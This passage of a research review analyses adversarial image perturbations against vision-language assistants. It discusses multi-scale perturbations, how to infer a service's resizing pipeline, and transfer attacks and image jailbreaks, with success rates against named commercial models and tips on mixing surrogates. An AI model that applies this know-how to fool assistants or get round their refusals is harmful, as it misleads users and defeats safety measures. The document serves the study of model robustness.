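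The argument for using several scales is clearer in a related problem in image protection. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds perturbations to personal photographs so that AI image editors can't alter them convincingly. The owner doesn't know how much an editor will shrink the photograph. The width of a 12-megapixel picture could shrink by a factor of anywhere from 1.7 to 7.1.

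If the owner knew the reduction exactly, one coarse grid would be enough. Suppose an editor shrinks the picture to a quarter of its width with an area filter. The owner can compute the best perturbation for the small picture and copy each value into a block of 4 × 4 pixels. The filter averages 16 equal values, so it returns exactly the perturbation the owner computed. No full-size perturbation limited to ε per pixel can do better, because averaging can't produce a value larger than ε.

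A perturbation built at a single scale is unreliable when the attacker doesn't know how much the editor will shrink the picture. The pattern becomes finer and may disappear if the picture shrinks more than expected, and it is too broad for the encoder to respond strongly if the picture shrinks less.

Guo and colleagues calculate how well a perturbation can do if it divides its strength evenly among scales, giving as much to waves with periods of 4 to 8 pixels as to those of 8 to 16, and so on. Let S be the largest possible reduction divided by the smallest. Let w be the natural logarithm of the width of the band to which the encoder responds well, meaning that its squared response is at least half the maximum. At every reduction in the range, the squared effect is at least

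w / [2(ln S + w)]

of the best possible for that reduction.

Suppose the band covers a fourfold range of frequencies, so w = ln 4. Taking the square root gives the effect itself, which is at least 50% of the best possible effect if S is 4, 41% if S is 16 and 35% if S is 64. Preparing for a much wider range of sizes therefore reduces the effect surprisingly little. The calculation assumes that the encoder responds linearly, that resizing removes only waves too fine for the new grid, and that the limit applies to the perturbation's total strength rather than to the change in each pixel. It also covers only disrupting an encoder's output, which is easier than steering an assistant towards a chosen answer.

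The same analysis shows a weakness in averaging over random sizes. An attacker who maximises the average squared effect does best by putting all the perturbation's strength into the single frequency with the largest average effect, even if that frequency fails at the largest and smallest sizes. The original form of EOT, which averages logarithms, should suffer less from this.

In their experiments, Guo and colleagues compared three ways of optimising the same kind of perturbation, at ε = 4, on 160 photographs. They measured how different the edited picture looked from an edit of the unprotected photograph, using LPIPS, a score that a neural network computes. Higher values mean that the perturbation disrupted the edit more. These are the results for one editor, FLUX.2-klein 4B:

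| Optimised for | Half the width | A quarter | An eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One size, about a megapixel | 0.211 | 0.148 | 0.075 |
| Random sizes (EOT) | 0.473 | 0.518 | 0.382 |
| Mostly the weakest size so far | 0.463 | 0.514 | 0.466 |

Most of the improvement came from using random sizes instead of one size. Concentrating on the size where the perturbation was weakest helped mainly when the image was shrunk the most, as the analysis predicts. Neither method used a sum of grids, so sampling different sizes can make a perturbation work across scales without layers. It is unknown whether adding layers would help further.

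The third method was less robust to compression than to resizing. On a smaller set of 40 photographs, its lowest score over the tested sizes was 0.398. Changing the resampling filter hardly affected that score, but JPEG compression at quality 75, applied after shrinking, cut it to 0.150, and a light blur cut it to 0.284. At ε = 4, many of the remaining changes were probably too faint to cross JPEG's rounding thresholds.

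### The price in visibility

Coarse changes can be easier to see at the same budget, because people notice patterns of medium width more readily than pixel-level noise. A thumbnail or phone screen also shrinks the photograph, which removes fine noise for the viewer just as a service's resizing removes it for the model. The broad patterns that still reach the encoder therefore remain visible to the viewer. Very gradual changes in brightness are an exception, because people are poor at noticing them.

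Guo and colleagues' measurements also support this. At ε = 4, the perturbation optimised for one size and the one optimised mostly for the weakest size had similar root-mean-square changes at full size, about 2.8 and 3.2 levels. After the researchers reduced the photographs to one megapixel, the LPIPS difference from the clean photograph was 0.111 for the first and 0.207 for the second. The small difference in overall strength probably can't explain why the LPIPS difference nearly doubled, so most of the increase should come from the second perturbation's broader patterns.

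The shapes themselves can also give an attack away. Fort and Lakshminarayanan turned a painting of Isaac Newton into pictures that both people and assistants recognised as Albert Einstein, Queen Elizabeth or Nikola Tesla. They count this as a success, because they want models to change their answers only when people would too. But such pictures don't help an attacker who needs the person and the assistant to see different things.

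The largest budgets in the turtle test come close to this. At ε = 100, the image no longer looked like an ordinary photograph. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini all described it as stylised or artistic, and Bing Copilot called the cannon "color-saturated".

A fair comparison would therefore hold visibility equal rather than ε. Guo and colleagues did this by fixing the LPIPS difference from the clean photograph at 0.10. Their method's lowest score for disrupting edits was 0.341, against 0.159 for the best earlier method. In that comparison, working at every size disrupted edits more at equal visibility, but LPIPS is a computed estimate, and the researchers did not ask human viewers. No equivalent comparison exists for the layered perturbations sent to assistants.

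## Does unknown input resolution explain failures against closed models?

Transfer attacks on closed assistants often fail, and one explanation is that the attacker doesn't know what size the image will be when it reaches the vision encoder. The attacker fits the perturbation to one pixel grid and the service resamples it onto another, so the fine pattern that fooled the surrogate models arrives blurred or misaligned with the encoder's patches. The strongest version of this explanation is that the mismatch causes nearly all failures. If so, an attacker who knew the resolution would fool a closed assistant about as often as an open model.

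The hypothesis therefore blames pipeline loss for the failures. The main alternative is model mismatch.

Hu and colleagues, who state the hypothesis most clearly, argue that perturbations made without knowledge of the pipeline transfer poorly or unpredictably because the target's resizing distorts their fine patterns. They don't claim that this is the only cause of failure. The resolution is also less secret than the hypothesis suggests, since OpenAI and Anthropic publish most of their resizing rules.

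### How an outsider can infer the resolution

Hu and colleagues had to work out what a service's pipeline did before they could build an attack around it. They used a task that people find trivial, counting the columns in a square grid of coloured cells.

If a cell's width is a whole multiple of the patch width, every edge between cells lies on a patch boundary. Each patch is then a single colour, no vector directly represents an edge, and the model tends to miscount. At other cell widths, many patches contain an edge and the model counts more accurately.

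Claude 3.7's accuracy dropped when the cells were 28, 42, 56, 70 or 84 pixels wide, all multiples of 14. This pattern suggests dynamic resolution. If the service had resized every picture to one fixed size, the cells would all have ended up the same width, and the pattern would have disappeared.

GPT-4o showed no regular drops until the researchers added blank space around the grids. The spacing of the drops then implied an input 32 patches wide, which fits 448 pixels with 14-pixel patches, 512 pixels with 16-pixel patches, and a few less common sizes. A further test strongly favoured 512 pixels, the size OpenAI's guide gave for the "low" detail setting, so here the method mainly confirmed a published number.

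### Knowing the pipeline helped a little

If the strong hypothesis is right, an attacker who knows the pipeline should see most failures disappear. Hu and colleagues tested this with attacks designed to fool one assistant and spare the other. Let π_A be the pipeline of the assistant to fool and π_B the pipeline of the assistant to spare. The attack minimises

Σ E[ℓ(F(a(π_A(x + δ)))) − ½ ℓ(F(a(π_B(x + δ))))],

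where the sum runs over three surrogates F, and a is a random change such as a crop or a flip. The loss ℓ is low when the surrogate gives the attacker's answer. The attack therefore gains from success after A's preprocessing and pays a penalty for success after B's.

The perturbation budget was ε = 8. The assistants described each image, and a judge model classified each description as matching the original category, the attacker's category, both or neither. An attack counted as a success only if the description matched the attacker's category and not the original.

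| Attack | ASR on GPT-4o | ASR on Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge of either pipeline | 78.5% | 13.5% |
| Made to fool GPT-4o and spare Claude | 86.5% | 4.5% |
| Made to fool Claude and spare GPT-4o | 62.5% | 18.5% |

The pipeline raised success by 8 points on GPT-4o and 5 points on Claude. Failures fell by 37% on GPT-4o but only 6% on Claude, which had most of the failures.

The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the strong hypothesis. These perturbations were designed to work through Claude's pipeline and fail through GPT-4o's, yet they fooled GPT-4o more than three times as often as Claude. Some difference between the models affected the results much more than the attack could by exploiting their pipelines.

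The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the input resolution, because the objective also penalised success on the other assistant. That penalty probably used up some of the perturbation budget, in which case knowing the resolution would have helped more on its own than the table suggests. A run with the penalty's factor of ½ set to zero would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report one.

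The gains are also less certain than they look. Hu and colleagues describe a test set of 1,000 images, but all six rates in the table are multiples of half a percentage point. This would be an odd coincidence with 1,000 images, whereas any rate measured on 200 images is a multiple of half a point. If the attacks were tested on only 200 images, the gain on Claude is 10 images and could be chance.

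The attack also used only part of the information it would have needed, because it simulated each service's resizing but relied on surrogate models in place of the encoder that processes the resized image.

### Attacks that ignore the pipeline often succeed

An attack that uses no information about the services should do badly if the resolution is the main obstacle. M-Attack-V2 uses none. These are the results that Zhao and colleagues report at ε = 16, with no added defence:

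| Target model | ASR, 100 image pairs | ASR, 1,000 image pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 53% |

Zhao and colleagues don't state the size of their images, but they say they follow the M-Attack protocol. The images were therefore probably 224 × 224 pixels, which is too small for GPT-6 Astra's default setting or Claude Sonnet 5.5 to resize.

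Resizing can't explain why the attack worked on 97% of images on Claude and 60% on GPT-6 Astra, unless the researchers sent very large images or the companies preprocess images in ways they don't document. Under Anthropic's rule, current Claude models don't resize square images up to 1,932 pixels wide, and GPT-6 Astra's default limit is much higher.

The high success rates on Claude are consistent with the hypothesis, since small images reach the encoder intact and the attacker would have had the right resolution without knowing it. But the hypothesis doesn't explain the failures on GPT-6 Astra, where the images should also have arrived intact.

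M-Attack-V2's success rates are also evidence against the hypothesis. The attack scored 99% on GPT-4o, which may enlarge small images to 512 pixels, but only 60% on GPT-6 Astra, which does not resize them. The two tests used different judge models, but this is unlikely to account for a drop of 39 percentage points.

Other attacks made on the same image pairs show how much the method matters. None of them used Claude's pipeline either, yet their success rates on Claude Sonnet 5.5 covered almost the whole range:

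- AttackVLM, an early method that matches image features on a single encoder, scored 1% to 2%.
- SSA-CWA scored 17%.
- AnyAttack scored 31%.
- The original M-Attack scored 85%.

An attacker using AttackVLM might have blamed Claude's unknown preprocessing for the failures, and would have been wrong.

### Changing only the surrogates

If the resolution decides whether an attack works, changing the surrogates should make little difference as long as the service stays the same. Zhao and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 with four pairs of surrogates against three older assistants:

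| Surrogate pair | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| CLIP, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| DINOv2, 14-pixel patches | 91% | 5% | 81% |

The success rate on Claude 3.7 ranged from 5% to 70%. An attacker who tried only 14-pixel surrogates would have concluded that Claude was nearly immune.

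The best reply is that the 32-pixel surrogate pair might do well on Claude because its coarser perturbations survive the resizing in Claude's pipeline, not because its sensitivities resemble Claude's.

The GPT-4o and Gemini columns are evidence against this reply, because the 32-pixel pair did worst in both. If coarse perturbations differed only in surviving resizing better, they should have had an advantage on every service that resizes images and no disadvantage on a service that doesn't.

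According to the published rules, older Claude models leave a square image at its original size up to about 1,090 pixels a side, so Claude 3.7 should have received a 224-pixel image unchanged. If so, shrinking doesn't explain why coarse perturbations helped more against Claude than against the other services. The cause could instead be an undocumented step that removes fine patterns, such as smoothing or compression, or an encoder that responds mainly to broad shapes.

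Matching the target's patch size didn't help either. Hu and colleagues inferred that Claude 3.7 uses 14-pixel patches, but the two surrogate pairs with 14-pixel patches were the least effective against it. The weakness of 14-pixel surrogates may also explain why Hu and colleagues had so little success on Claude, because their three surrogates were large encoders that probably all use 14-pixel patches.

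Attackers can avoid the problem by mixing surrogates. When Zhao and colleagues combined the two 32-pixel CLIP encoders with two others, the six combinations they tried succeeded 97% to 99% of the time on GPT-4o, 59% to 73% on Claude 3.7 and 90% to 97% on Gemini 2.5. The three services have different pipelines, and attackers didn't need to know the details of any of them.

Changing only the surrogates also raised success on the hardest current targets. Adding two models that aren't CLIP encoders, InternVL3-1B and a version of DINOv2, raised it from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra, from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 76% to 83% on GPT-6 Luna. At least some of the failures on GPT-6 Astra therefore came from the choice of surrogates.

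### Failures when nothing is hidden

Researchers who run open models can inspect every preprocessing step. If hidden resolution were the whole problem, transfer between open models should be easy.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked and tested more than 40 open models. Their attack had a different goal from M-Attack's. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer requests it should refuse, and they wanted a single image that would do this for many different requests. They adjusted the image to maximise

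Σ log P(harmful answer | request, image),

where the sum runs over many pairs of requests and answers, and over all the attacked models.

Every image worked on the model it was made for, but hardly any effect carried over to other models. Images made on eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on models outside the group. Some of these failures may have involved a change of resolution, because different encoders can require different input sizes. But images transferred no better between models that shared a vision encoder, even though those models should also have shared an input size.

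One comparison almost completely rules out resizing as the cause of the failure. Schaeffer and colleagues used two models that started with the same vision encoder, language model and connector (the small network that passes the encoder's vectors to the language model). The developers trained the first model's connector and language model together in one stage. They trained the second model in two stages, first the connector alone and then both parts together. A jailbreak image made on the first model didn't work on the second.

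As the paper describes it, training leaves the vision encoder unchanged in both versions. If so, both language models received vectors from the same encoder for the same image, and neither resizing nor encoder mismatch can explain the failure. It must have arisen in the connector or the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues also conclude that the way the vectors enter the language model plays a critical role.

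Attacks partly transferred between models that were even more alike. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the answers were, and the attacked model's answers scored about 87.5%. On models trained with some additional data, the image raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. On a later version of the attacked model, trained for three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, compared with roughly 30% without an attack. Images made using eight very similar models together worked almost fully on a ninth, except when the ninth was the model with two training stages.

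These results show that known preprocessing doesn't guarantee transfer. They are weaker evidence about attacks like M-Attack, which only have to change the encoder's output, whereas a jailbreak also depends on how a particular language model responds to that output. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that their images may have overfit the attacked models because images can vary so much. A 512 × 512 image can take roughly 10 to the power of 1.9 million forms, while a text attack of 20 tokens can take around 10 to the power of 100. The researchers don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, and they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated methods.

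### Where unknown preprocessing does serious harm

The strongest evidence that unknown input resolution explains these failures comes from Sitawarin and colleagues' tests of query-based attacks on image classifiers. Attacks that ignored resizing needed perturbations several times as large as they did when images weren't resized, and accounting for resizing removed most or all of that increase.

The researchers found the same pattern with preprocessing that doesn't change the image's size. The table again shows how large a perturbation HopSkipJump needed to cause any wrong answer.

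| Preprocessing | Attack ignores it | Attack accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | not applicable |
| 4-bit colour | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

With JPEG compression, the informed attack needed a smaller perturbation than with no preprocessing, probably because it could exploit JPEG's rounding thresholds.

Query-based attacks lose so much effectiveness because they work by making small changes to an image and checking whether the answer changes. If preprocessing cancels most of those changes, the attacker learns nothing from most queries. Sending more queries doesn't solve the problem. In the tests where Sitawarin and colleagues varied the number of queries, the perturbations stopped shrinking after about 10,000, and those from the uninformed attack never became as small as those from the informed one.

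A transfer attack avoids this difficulty because the attacker computes the perturbation on surrogates before sending the image. Unknown preprocessing can still weaken the perturbation, but it can't disrupt the search for it. The sevenfold loss that Sitawarin and colleagues report in their worst example therefore shouldn't be assumed to apply to M-Attack.

Even for query-based attacks, knowing the preprocessing recovered much less of the attack's strength when the system applied several steps in a row. For QEBA, an attack that aimed for a chosen wrong label, the perturbation size was 19.1 without preprocessing. When the system shrank the image from 1,024 to 256 pixels, cropped it to 224 and rounded it to 8-bit values, the size was 122.4 for the uninformed attack and 97.9 for the informed one. With JPEG instead of rounding, the sizes were 283.1 and 153.7. Commercial services also apply several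 steps in a row, so knowing all of them might not restore an attack's full strength.

Attackers may be able to work out an undisclosed input resolution by querying the model. On classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, Sitawarin and colleagues needed about 49 queries on average to identify a common resizing method, and 632 when they allowed for any size from 200 to 800 pixels.

### Weighing the other explanations

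Attacks can fail because of encoder mismatch, the perturbation budget or the attacker's goal, even when the pipeline stays the same. The earlier bell-curve calculation makes some of these effects comparable by converting each change in success rate into a change in attack strength.

| What changed | Target model | ASR before and after | Change in strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack used the pipeline, with the penalty | GPT-4o | 78.5% to 86.5% | +0.3 |
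| Attack used the pipeline, with the penalty | Claude 3.7 | 13.5% to 18.5% | +0.2 |
| CLIP surrogates, from 14-pixel to 32-pixel patches | Claude 3.7 | 6% to 70% | +2.1 |
| CLIP surrogates, from 14-pixel to 32-pixel patches | GPT-4o | 94% to 79% | −0.7 |
| Two surrogates of other kinds added | GPT-6 Astra | 60% to 73% | +0.4 |
| Budget raised from 4 to 8 | GPT-6 Astra | 13% to 44% | +1.0 |
| Budget raised from 8 to 16 | GPT-6 Astra | 44% to 68% | +0.6 |

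The studies used different images, budgets and judges, so small differences in the last column mean little. But on Claude 3.7, changing the surrogates had about ten times the effect of using the pipeline, which is too large a gap for differences between judges to explain.

The perturbation budget, ε, explains why weak perturbations fail, but not why some assistants resist better than others. At ε = 4, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 57% of images on Grok 4.7 and 13% on GPT-6 Astra. At ε = 8, the rates were 98% and 44%. The budgets were the same for both models, so the difference must lie in the models or their services.

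The measured success rate depends on the attacker's goal, even when the images and the service are identical. The judge found 97% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's descriptions of the perturbed images similar to the goal image, but only 48% of the descriptions matched every keyword. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 60% and 20%. If a study required every keyword to match, most attacks on both assistants would count as failures.

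Encoder mismatch is the most plausible main cause of the failures on small images. It would explain why changing surrogates has a large effect and why the best surrogates differ from one assistant to another. It isn't proven, because nobody outside the companies can inspect the encoders. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-6 Astra to resist such perturbations, or added an undisclosed filter.

The question is still open for large photographs. An attack could lose much of its strength if the attacker didn't expect the service to shrink the picture. But the transfer tests that report image size used small pictures, so they can't show how often this happens.

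### An experiment that would separate the causes

A controlled test should start with an open model, so that researchers can switch the preprocessing on and off. They would perturb large photographs in four ways, each with the same goal image, budget and number of optimisation steps, and with no penalty for success elsewhere. All the images would then be resized in the same way before reaching the target model.

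| | Computed on the target's own encoder | Computed on a different encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Attack includes the true resizing | A | B |
| Attack assumes the wrong size | C | D |

If each letter stands for a success rate, B − D is the loss from not knowing the resolution in a transfer attack, and A − B is the loss from encoder mismatch. Under the strong hypothesis, B would be close to A and D far lower. If encoder mismatch is the main cause, B and D would be similar and both well below A.

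Also testing attacks optimised over random sizes would show whether an attacker needs the exact resolution or just a rough range. Repeating the test with 224-pixel images, a second perturbation budget and a stricter goal would show whether the answer depends on those choices.

A similar test is possible on GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, because its detail setting changes the resizing, apparently without changing the model. Researchers could make one set of perturbations for the full size that "original" keeps and another for the small size that "low" produces, then send both sets at both settings. If resolution explains the failures, each set should work at the setting it was made for and fail at the other. If both sets fail about equally often at both settings, the cause must be something else.

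The test would also need clean photographs at both settings, since an assistant may describe a small image less accurately even without an attack. The test would need more images than most of these studies used. With separate images in each condition, researchers would need about 360 per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 60% to 70%. Using the same photographs in every condition should reduce that number.
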